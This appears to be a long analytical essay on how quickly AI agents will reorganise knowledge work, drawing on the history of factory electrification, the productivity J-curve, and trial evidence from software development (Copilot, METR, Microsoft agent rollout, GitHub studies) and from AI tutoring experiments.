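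In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts to each machine. The machines had to stand near a shaft, even if that didn't suit the order of the work, and all the shafts turned even if only one machine was in use. The first owners to electrify often replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept everything else. This saved some fuel but changed little about how the factory worked.

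The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of production, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Workers had more autonomy, so firms had to change how they hired and trained people. Few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still ran, so many waited until the old plant wore out. In 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took about two more decades to reach half.

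An insurance office could make the same mistake with agents. Suppose a claim takes 20 working days to settle but only three hours of work, and spends the rest of the time waiting for four people. If each of them gets an agent that does their part nine times faster, the work shrinks to 20 minutes but the claim still takes nearly 20 days. To settle it in a day, the insurer could have one agent handle the whole claim and ask a person to check only the large payments. It would then have to rewrite its rules on who may approve what, satisfy its auditors, and find other work for most of the four people.

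### Why productivity can fall before it rises

Reorganising costs money before it brings any benefit. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described how this affects productivity figures in their 2021 paper *The Productivity J-Curve*. When a firm adopts a major new technology, its staff spend time redesigning procedures, retraining and organising data. This work creates intangible capital, which consists of assets with no physical form, such as a better way of handling claims.

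National statistics count the hours staff spend on this work as an input but mostly leave the new procedures out of output, so measured productivity falls at first. Later, the procedures raise output, but the statistics don't count them as an input, so measured productivity overstates the improvement. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit of output a year. It moves ten of them to redesigning its work around agents for two years, and keeps five of them on this in the third year. In the table below, each person-year of redesign counts as one unit of new procedures.

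| Year | Staff on redesign | Output of each other employee | Measured output | Output including new procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.05 | 94.5 | 104.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.15 | 109.3 | 114.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.25 | 125 | 125 |

Measured productivity drops by 10% in the first year, although everyone is working as well as before. It then rises by 39% between years 1 and 4, but the rise would be 25% if the new procedures were counted as output. The firm loses 15.5 units of ordinary output over the first two years and does not make up the loss until about three months into year 4, so a manager who judged the project after 18 months would probably cancel it.

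The dip is easy to miss in a whole economy. If firms with 5% of all workers were in year 1 and nobody else had started, national output would be 0.5% lower. The effect can still add up over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the intangible assets that go with computers and software would put US productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official figure.

People on the slow side use the J-curve to explain why gains take so long, but the fast side can use it too. Productivity figures would be weak if agents were changing little, or if many firms were midway through a rapid reorganisation. The theory also leaves the length of the dip open. It was two years for this invented firm, but agents might shorten it by doing some of the redesign. If they did four fifths of it, the firm would need to spare two people instead of ten, and its output would fall by 2% in the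 first year.

### Learning on the job

An AI model does not learn from its work as a new employee usually does. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and ordinary use does not change them. An agent that discovers a client wants invoices in two currencies can keep this in the text it is working from or save it to a file of notes. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point about learning on the job in a follow-up essay, *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). With enough instructions, an agent might learn to use software released after its training, but the next user would have to give it the same help again.

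Notes work well for facts such as the two currencies, and less well for skills that people find hard to put into words. In 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, compared the problem to teaching the saxophone by having each student make one attempt and leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong for the next student to read, but no student will play well, however good the notes become.

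Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, said on Patel's podcast in October 2025 that fixing agents' shortcomings would take about a decade. These included their inability to keep learning after training and their lack of skill at using a computer. He said this three months before Anthropic previewed Cowork, so he was not judging the office agents that firms can buy now.

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on what happens at work. In Patel's September 2026 discussion, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Charlie O'Neill of Baseten explained why this is difficult, according to Zhang's Chinese-language account, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"). After hundreds of small updates on one firm's tasks, a model begins to lose general abilities it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning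 changes the weights less, so it does less damage but also adds little new knowledge.

All three expected faster updates to solve the problem eventually. Companies now release a new model every few months, and they could move to every week, every day and finally every hour. O'Neill pointed to the code editor Cursor, whose developers test a new version of their model every five hours and release it if it has improved. But Cursor is a single product with many users and a clear test of success. A law firm has far less data and may not want lessons from its clients' files to end up in a model other firms use.

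Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more critical of today's models but more confident that this defect can be fixed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, yet he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He and Javed founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so they have a stake in the claim.

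Patel has changed sides on timing. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he recalls that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He still thinks the gap in learning is real. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but cannot be his video editor. But he now thinks AI will become very good at AI research, because a computer can measure many of its goals, and will then find the missing abilities. He expects this to produce as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

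Nathan Lambert, who writes about how companies train models, doubts that last step. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he agrees that models will be superhuman at the engineering behind AI within a few years, but he expects this to make experiments much easier without dramatically changing the nature of the models. O'Neill similarly distinguished improving a known measure from choosing a new direction, where nobody can specify the goal in advance. If learning on the job turns out to need a new direction, automated research may be slow to find it.

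Patel's change of mind weakens the argument as a reason to expect the transition to take decades, but the argument is still useful as a description of the present. An agent that forgets what it learned yesterday can do many self-contained tasks, but it is a poor replacement for an employee valued for knowing the firm.

### Replies from the fast side

People who expect a fast transition say electricity is the wrong comparison. Power companies had to build stations and lay cables, while any office with an internet connection can use an agent. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response to Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI with search engines, social media and smartphones, which took years to take off.

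This deals with delivery but not with reorganisation. David's factory owners gained little even after the cables arrived, because the layout of their factories held them back. Offices should be easier to reorganise, since changing an approval process requires no building work and there is less old machinery to wear out first. David noted that the new factory layouts appeared first in fast-growing industries that were building new plants anyway. New firms designed around agents would likewise have nothing to rebuild, and could take business from older firms without waiting for them to change. This would be hardest where the law protects existing professions, as with the bans on AI legal advice that Kapoor and colleagues mention.

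The fast side also points out that people have taken up AI more quickly than earlier technologies. In the study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while the personal computer reached 20% in three years. They object that computers were expensive and that many of the AI users hardly used it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* answers that surveys of adults leave out AI that firms build into their own systems, and probably miss the heaviest users. Both objections are fair, because counting users overstates how much work has changed, and a survey of individuals can miss a firm that runs agents around the clock.

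The boldest reply is that capable agents will remove the obstacles themselves, as Aschenbrenner expected drop-in remote workers to do. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code, as evidence that AI is taking over the work of building products. Narayanan and Kapoor remain extremely sceptical of agents as "drop-in replacements" for workers, because firms would still have to test them carefully and fit them into existing work. Even if agents do the technical work, people still have to approve the changes, and nobody has shown how much agents can shorten that step.

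*AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes much of the argument about speed. It calls Narayanan and Kapoor "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Its main objection is that a slow start is weak evidence of how large the eventual change will be.

### Where the two sides disagree

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people disagree about whether AI will transform society mainly because they hold different beliefs about how technology changes history, and much less because of technical facts. Sarma and colleagues similarly found that people with the same training, organisation and data often reach very different conclusions. New evidence may therefore persuade fewer people than one would hope.

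The forecasts have moved closer together. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a chance above 50% that an explosion in AI progress would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, who argued in 2025 for timelines of several decades, gave it about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In a slow transition, agents would still do less than half of knowledge work at the end of 2044. If Erdil means that AI will actually be doing the work by 2040, even he expects a faster change than that.

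Few people on either side have put numbers on the separate points below, so most of the entries spell out what their arguments imply.

| Point of disagreement | Prediction of the fast side | Prediction of the slow side |
|---|---|---|
| Whether success on test tasks carries over to ordinary work | Agents that can finish month-long test projects soon do similar work for firms | Gains at work stay modest, and agents mostly help people instead of replacing them |
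| Whether agents will learn on the job | They will by about 2030, through constant retraining or methods that AI helps to discover | Developers have to solve the problem field by field, and sometimes firm by firm |
| How much people let agents do alone | Checks become rare as agents become more reliable | People keep approving important steps, and supervising AI becomes a growing part of their jobs |
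| Whether AI research speeds itself up | AI matches the best human researchers in 2027 or soon after, and progress accelerates | Engineering gets much faster, but experiments, data and the need for new ideas limit the gain |
| How long firms take to reorganise | A few years, because agents do much of the work and new firms have no old procedures | Decades, as with electricity and computers |
| What happens to output and jobs | Growth or job losses become too large to miss by about 2030 | Change is gradual and reaches different industries at different times |

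## Evidence from software work

Programming is the natural place to start testing these predictions because programmers have had assistants and agents for longer than most other knowledge workers, and the systems that store their code record almost every change they make. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) call software by far the most advanced application of generative AI and warn that their estimates may not hold in other fields. If agents have changed programming only modestly so far, they have probably changed most office work less.

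In trials that timed people at work, the effect of AI tools ranged from a 56% cut in task time to a 19% increase. The oldest and weakest tool produced the biggest saving, so the choice of task and measure must matter a good deal.

### Code completion

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022, just before GitHub opened Copilot to everyone. Each programmer had to write a simple web server in JavaScript and was timed until the code passed 12 automatic tests. The researchers gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, so the Copilot group needed 55.8% less time. Only 35 people in each group finished, so the margin of error was wide, from 21% to 89%.

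The task suited the tool because nobody had to understand a large body of existing code or satisfy a reviewer. In a later trial inside one company, developers with AI were only about 21% faster (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, *How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of this research, reports that every later study of a broader population found a smaller effect than GitHub's.

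*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three later trials of ordinary work, covering 4,867 developers. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran the trials in 2022 and 2023. Each company chose at random which developers to offer Copilot first, and the researchers counted the pull requests each developer completed per week.

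Many developers ignored the offer of Copilot. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and the figure reached 42.5% only after two reminder emails five months later. Comparing everyone who was offered Copilot with the control group would therefore understate its effect on the people who used it. Suppose 40% of the people offered a tool use it, and the whole group completes 10% more work than the control group. If the offer made no difference to those who ignored it, the users must have completed about 25% more. Cui and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation to estimate that Copilot raised users' completed pull requests by 26%.

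The true figure could plausibly be between 6% and 46%. The range is wide because programmers' output varies a lot from week to week and the groups differed in their access to Copilot only briefly. Microsoft ended its trial early because developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted Copilot too. Newer and more junior staff gained the most, as did less experienced programmers in Peng and colleagues' trial.

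### A trial in which AI slowed people down

By 2025, most studies had found that AI made programmers faster, but few had covered experts working on projects they knew well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a METR trial of such experts, designed to avoid two weaknesses in the earlier research. One was using tasks such as building a basic web server, which probably resembles a lot of the code that models learned from and so gives the AI an unfair advantage. The other was measuring output by the number of pull requests, which can rise without anyone doing more work, for example when people split their changes into smaller pieces.

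The study's 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large and mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for new contributions. Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The tasks averaged about two hours.

The researchers then randomly assigned each task to one of two conditions. On 136 tasks the developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it would not help, and on the other 110 they could not use generative AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a chat assistant and an early agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour and recorded their screens. Because the developers defined every task before it was assigned, nobody could make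 the AI look better by choosing easier work or dividing a task in two afterwards.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. This estimate adjusts for the AI group getting slightly harder tasks by chance. Without that adjustment, tasks took 34% longer.

Everyone had expected the opposite. The table applies each percentage to a task that would take an hour without AI.

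| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 37 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 37 |
| Developers' forecast before starting | 46 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 48 |
| Measured | 71 |

The recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that much of what an organisation knows is not written down.

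Inexperience with Cursor is a less convincing explanation for the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the rest. Developers also showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use.

The trial's sixteen participants worked on unusually demanding projects and cannot represent all programmers. Becker and colleagues say that their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also expected more reliable models to help even these experts. The models they tested are now far behind the best, so the trial is poor evidence about what agents can do today. But the gap between how much programmers believed the tools sped them up and the measured effect could easily recur with better tools.

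### Felt speed and measured speed

Developers in METR's study thought they were about 20% faster when they were slower. Copilot users in the study by Peng and colleagues instead underestimated their gain, putting it at 35% when the measured figure was 55.8%.

In that earlier trial, the control group, who had never used Copilot, also guessed 35% on average after watching a one-minute video about it. This matched the estimate from people who had used it for over an hour. METR's developers also changed their estimate only slightly, from 24% before the trial to 20% after it. In both trials, people seem to have reported what they expected from AI more than what they had experienced.

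It is understandable that programmers misjudge how much AI speeds them up, because nobody does the same task twice under the same conditions and compares the times. Some of METR's developers said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken ease for speed. Surveys that ask programmers how much faster agents make them are therefore weak evidence of how fast the transition will be, whether the programmers report doubled speed or no gain.

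### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It involved 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In the results published in February (METR, 2026), the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out the possibility that AI had no effect.

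METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because random assignment would bar them from using AI on about half of their tasks. Others took part but withheld certain tasks, as between 30% and 50% of the developers admitted. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks on which he could not use AI.

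Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 80, a saving of 20%. If she keeps those two out of the trial because she doesn't want to do them by hand, the researchers will measure a saving of only 5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Agents made task times harder to measure, because developers often started one on a task and worked on something else while they waited. If an agent runs for 40 minutes and its user then spends five minutes checking it, it is unclear whether the task took five minutes or 45.

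METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up for these developers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that recent models materially speed developers up, though METR calls its data very weak evidence of how much. The refusals show that programmers value these tools highly, but not that the tools save as much time as people think, because the first group judged its own speed so badly.

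Better designs are possible, but each has a drawback. METR could pay more for a short, intensive trial, or set everyone the same tasks, though these would be artificial, like the web server task. It could also assign each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop people from withholding individual tasks from the study, but even more people would refuse to join.

### Microsoft's rollout of agents

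The largest later studies avoid these refusals by using records of what people did, without randomly assigning agents. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from 5 January to 29 April 2026. The company had given them access to one or both of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, which are agents that users direct with typed instructions.

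The researchers had to estimate how much adopters would have merged without an agent. They selected engineers who used one of the tools in the week of 5–11 January and had regularly merged pull requests before then. For comparison, they sampled engineers who never used either tool, divided them at random into ten groups, and calculated each group's daily average of merged pull requests.

They then looked for the combination of the ten averages that had best tracked the adopters' output over the previous 15 months. If adopters had always merged 1.2 times as many pull requests as some mix of the groups, for example, they assumed that this ratio would have continued. They used the ten groups' actual output from January to April to predict the adopters' output for the same months. The adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

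This method cancels out anything that affects everyone, such as a holiday or a company-wide deadline. As a check, the researchers pretended the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025, a date when nothing had changed. They found a difference of −1.1%, indistinguishable from zero.

Engineers chose for themselves whether to adopt agents, and the check cannot rule out that some did so because they were about to start work that suited an agent. It also cannot rule out an effect on the comparison group. If colleagues without agents spent more time reviewing the adopters' extra pull requests, they would have merged fewer of their own, making the prediction too low and the 24% too high.

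The gain lasted through April. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The researchers also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks with three days of agent use than in weeks with none, and 50% more in weeks with five or more days. The researchers treat this as an association, since people may use agents most in weeks when their tasks are easier.

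Microsoft had offered its engineers other versions of Copilot for several years, and these already included an agent inside the code editor, though not everyone used them. The 24% gain is therefore on top of whatever those tools had added. Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, and they acknowledge that this may have shaped their work.

Engineers were much more likely to try Copilot CLI if people around them used it. Their odds of trying it were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same second-level manager had used it in the past two weeks as when none had. Similar people tend to work together, so imitation may explain only part of this. Seniority and years at the company mattered much less.

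### What a merged pull request measures

Cui and colleagues treat a pull request as a unit of work because, they argue, each company's habits keep the size of its pull requests fairly steady. This is reasonable when people write all the code, but agents can change those habits. If an engineer goes from merging five pull requests a week to six, the extra one may be a feature that customers wanted. It may also come from splitting one change in two, tidying a screen that nobody had complained about, or repairing a mistake that her agent made earlier in the week.

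Extra work is often worth less than the work people were already doing, because most teams do the important things first. Several Microsoft engineers said agents let them do jobs they would otherwise have skipped. One had an agent split a huge test project into five files. Such tidying can save time later, but nobody had done it because other work mattered more.

Agents can also let people do valuable work that they couldn't do before. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 GitHub developers who started using Claude Code. In the month they adopted it, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. About two thirds of the increase remained when the researchers left out changes that carried Claude's name. A trial that times people on tasks they already know how to do would not measure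 this benefit. But a developer may install an agent because she has just decided to write something in a new language, so Quispe and Xu do not claim that the agent caused the whole increase.

Counting lines of code is no better. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes that this does not mean eight times as much research. For the public code of OpenAI's Codex, Epoch AI instead had AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged change without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, one contributor's output would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. This method addresses the problem of one change being split into several, but it does not measure whether the changes were worth making.

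### Gains that faded and code that became harder to follow

Studies of public GitHub projects are less encouraging than Microsoft's. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) compared projects that began accepting agents' pull requests, mostly in spring and summer 2025, with similar projects that had not. They counted commits, which are saved sets of changes, usually smaller than a pull request.

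After adopting agents, 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI tools had 36% more commits on average, compared with only 3% more in 117 projects whose developers already used AI code editors. In the second group, commits initially rose by 16% to 28%, but the gain soon disappeared, and by the sixth month commits were about 35% below the level expected without agents. These projects were larger and busier, so their maintainers may have had less time to check the agents' work.

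Code quality fell in both groups. Agarwal and colleagues ran a program that scans code for likely faults and scores how hard it is to follow. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity scores by about 39%. In the projects that already used AI editors, complexity rose even though developers were adding no more code than expected. But the rise began two months before the first agent pull request, so agents may not have caused all of it.

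Complex code makes each later change take a little longer, because the person or agent making it has more to understand first. These delays add up over time, so a study that ends after four or six months will record most of the extra output and little of the slowdown. Murphy-Hill and colleagues did not measure code quality, which they call the pressing open question.

The Microsoft study also discusses an earlier study of public projects that adopted Cursor, in which the gain faded in the second month and was gone by the third. The engineers in the Microsoft study resemble the projects that gained little, since they too could already use AI in their editors, yet they merged 24% more for four months. One possible reason is that a whole project's average falls as less enthusiastic members start using the tool, while the Microsoft study followed a fixed group of early adopters. Another is that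 the agents had improved since the earlier study.

Demirer and colleagues tracked developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release in early 2025. The tool's effect on their commits stabilized over the summer, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November. Developers who had adopted Copilot in 2022, when its underlying model stayed the same, showed no such rise. This suggests that the rise came more from the stronger model than from developers' growing skill at using it.

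Most public projects had barely begun to use agents in mid-2025. In *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, Raida and Hou (2026) counted 25,264 agent pull requests in 2,361 popular projects from May to July 2025. The typical project had received only one or two, and one person usually oversaw the agent's work.

### From writing code to releasing software

Before new code reaches users, the team has to review it, test it with the rest of the program, and decide when to release it. Suppose a team writes 20 changes a week and can review 22. If an agent raises the number written to 30, the team merges 22 a week, a gain of 10%, and the review queue grows by eight each week. After two months, about 64 changes are waiting, which is nearly three weeks of reviewing. Customers then wait longer for new features than before, even though the team is writing 50% more changes.

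Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the gain remains after each stage. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows how much each type of output rose 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. They estimated separate effects for unattended agents and for agents working alongside the developer.

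| Output | Code completion | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

Releases are numbered versions of a program that people can install. An agent that more than doubled a developer's commits raised the number of releases by a fifth. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users but hardly at all among Codex users.

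The gains in the upper rows are less impressive than they look. Agents tend to write wordy code, which inflates the number of lines. The figures are also averages of each person's percentage change, so they give great weight to people who do little. If one developer goes from two commits to four and another from 50 to 55, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 13%.

People also tend to adopt tools when they start new work, and would have written more code then anyway. To estimate this bias, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to tools without AI. Commits rose about 23% after people adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any computer. Some of that rise may be a real benefit, so they treat 23% as the most that the bias could add. This is far below 109%, but close to the effect of agents on releases. The fairer comparison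 for releases would be Docker's effect on releases, and they found that non-AI tools had much smaller effects than AI at every stage.

They explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They fitted the model to the results for code completion, which helps only with writing code. If people's effort at a stage stays the same, its output grows by a factor G when the stage before it grows by a factor A:

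G = (0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

If A is 2, so that twice as much arrives from the previous stage, G is about 1.43. If A is 10, G is only about 1.59, and it never exceeds that however large A gets, because the first term can only shrink towards zero. More code does not remove the need for people to review, test and decide.

The limits add up over several stages. The formula implies that if AI could write unlimited code but did nothing else, releases, which come five stages later, would rise by about 9%. Agents working alongside developers raised releases by 20%, because they also help with later stages, for instance by summarising changes for reviewers. Unattended agents raised pull requests by more than twice as much as commits, since they can open pull requests themselves. The maximum gain therefore depends on which stages still need people. The model is a simplification, and Demirer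 and colleagues regard its numbers as suggestive.

Developers added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month to Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. In Google's app store and the store for Chrome browser extensions, the number of new products also rose or stopped falling, without more use. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may take longer than three months to find an audience. These stores also leave out the software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

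### What the results imply for each side

People who expect a slow transition can point to the gap between writing code and releasing it. Paul David described a similar pattern in factories, where a better motor achieved little until owners rearranged the work around it. Early adopters at Microsoft merged 24% more pull requests in the same hours, so they spent about 19% less time on each. If the extra pull requests are worth as much as the old ones, agents saved even these early adopters at a leading software company only about a fifth of their working time on code, far short of the half of all knowledge work that a fast transition requires.

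Those who forecast fast uptake have a good counterargument based on the trend. Agents have had larger effects than code completion at every stage from lines of code to releases. Claude Code's effect grew when a better model arrived, without its users having to reorganise, which is hard to reconcile with the view that better models speed things up only a little. Agents have also moved from writing code to opening pull requests. If they become trustworthy enough to review and test each other's work, the bottleneck that now supports the slow forecast would ease.

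The evidence is also already old. The Microsoft data end in April 2026, and the longest time horizons have roughly doubled since then. The developers studied by Demirer and colleagues had all adopted their tools by December 2025. The figures are therefore better evidence of how agents spread through software work in their first year than of what today's agents could do there. Releases are probably the most useful number to watch. If they start to catch up with commits in data from the second half of 2026, agents are getting past the stages of the work that depend on people. If commits keep rising sharply while releases grow by a fifth, faster coding will mostly have added to the work waiting at those stages.

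## Evidence from tutoring

Teaching is knowledge work, and exams measure its results more directly than pull request counts measure a programmer's. Researchers have given generative AI to students in several countries and then tested them without it. In most of these trials the AI answered questions while students worked, though in a few it planned or taught a whole lesson. Some students learned less than classmates who had only their books, while others learned about as much as they would have from a human tutor. Much of the difference seems to come from what students ask the AI to do and how much teachers prepare beforehand.

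### Why better practice can mean less learning

Suppose a student has to find the line that passes through the point (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. She must find the given line's slope, 2/3, remember that parallel lines have equal slopes, write the equation of a line with that slope through the point, and simplify it to 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. If a chatbot gives her the final equation, she gets full marks for the exercise without doing any of this. Because the chatbot did the work, she will probably do worse on an exam question with a different line than a classmate who struggled through the problem alone.

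In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in a trial at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Their main analysis covers 839 students. Each class had four 90-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15% of the term's maths. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised on a set of problems and sat a closed-book exam with very similar ones.

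The researchers randomly assigned classes, within the limits of the timetable, to three groups that differed only in what students could use during practice. One group had books and notes. A second had "GPT Base", a chat window running GPT-4 with a short instruction to help with the problem. A third had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model with a much longer prompt. Teachers supplied the correct solution and common mistakes for each problem, and the prompt instructed GPT-4 to ask what the student had tried and to give hints instead of the answer.

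| Group | Students | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 320 | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 242 | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4 with tutoring prompt | 277 | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Plain GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or 5.4 points, though the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 points. With a tutoring prompt, practice scores more than doubled and exam scores barely changed.

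GPT-4 was also often wrong. Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. If wrong answers had misled students, the students should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the ones GPT-4 usually got wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this for errors of logic, by far the most common kind. A simpler explanation, based on the chat logs, may be that most students with plain GPT-4 just asked for the answer. Those with the tutoring prompt sent more messages, and over the four sessions they increasingly attempted the problems themselves.

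Discouraging copying removed the harm, but the students with the tutoring prompt still learned no more than classmates with a textbook. Students with plain GPT-4 did not realize they had learned less, and those with the tutoring prompt wrongly thought they had done significantly better in the exam. METR's programmers similarly misjudged their own speed.

The trial covered one subject at one school, when chatbots were still new. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that they had tested a single tool with fairly simple prompts (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). The result is therefore good evidence that AI can harm learning, but weaker evidence of how often it does.

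### Asking for an explanation or for the answer

An ordinary chatbot can also help. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. About half of the students, chosen at random, were allowed to use AI and had ChatGPT open on their screens. Everyone then took a short test without AI. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, again without AI.

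Students who could use AI got 63.5% of the first test right, compared with 56.3% for the others, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. A week later the scores were 53.9% and 50.0%, a gain of 0.21. If AI had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. More students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it lowers the gain on that test to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

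About a third of the students who could use ChatGPT did not use it. A research assistant read the others' conversations and found that 46 students had used it mainly to explain things, 7 had made it do the work, and 20 had done both. Those seven students' essays that day were 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's, but their unaided essays a week later were slightly worse than the control group's. Seven students are far too few to establish a pattern, and a language model that sorted the same conversations counted 18 students in that group.

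Experiments that randomly assign students to different ways of using AI are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six that tried to steer some learners towards working with the AI instead of delegating to it. In four of them, the steered students did better on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. One of the four is the Turkish trial, where students using GPT-4 with a tutoring prompt scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in the exam than students using plain GPT-4. In one of the other two, researchers gave students written advice on how to learn with ChatGPT. The students pasted fewer questions into it but did no better in the exam.

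Students can also do much better work with AI without learning more. Contractor and Reyes include an earlier study of 69 children aged 10 to 17 who were learning to program. Those who used an AI code generator did 1.67 standard deviations better on the training tasks than those who didn't, which is a very large gain, but they scored no higher on a test immediately afterwards.

### Trials that found gains

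Contractor and Reyes combined 14 earlier trials that compared students who had studied with and without AI on a test taken without it. On average, AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations (interval 0.08 to 0.29). This is about twice the median effect of educational programmes tested in randomised trials (0.10) and two thirds of the average effect of structured human tutoring (0.29).

The average may be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish a small trial if it finds a large effect. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated review of AI in mathematics teaching, cites a paper that adjusted for this bias and found no evidence that ChatGPT improved learning. The review's own conclusion is cautiously positive, and it suggests that AI may help most when teachers combine it with regular lessons, group work or sessions that a teacher or tutor leads.

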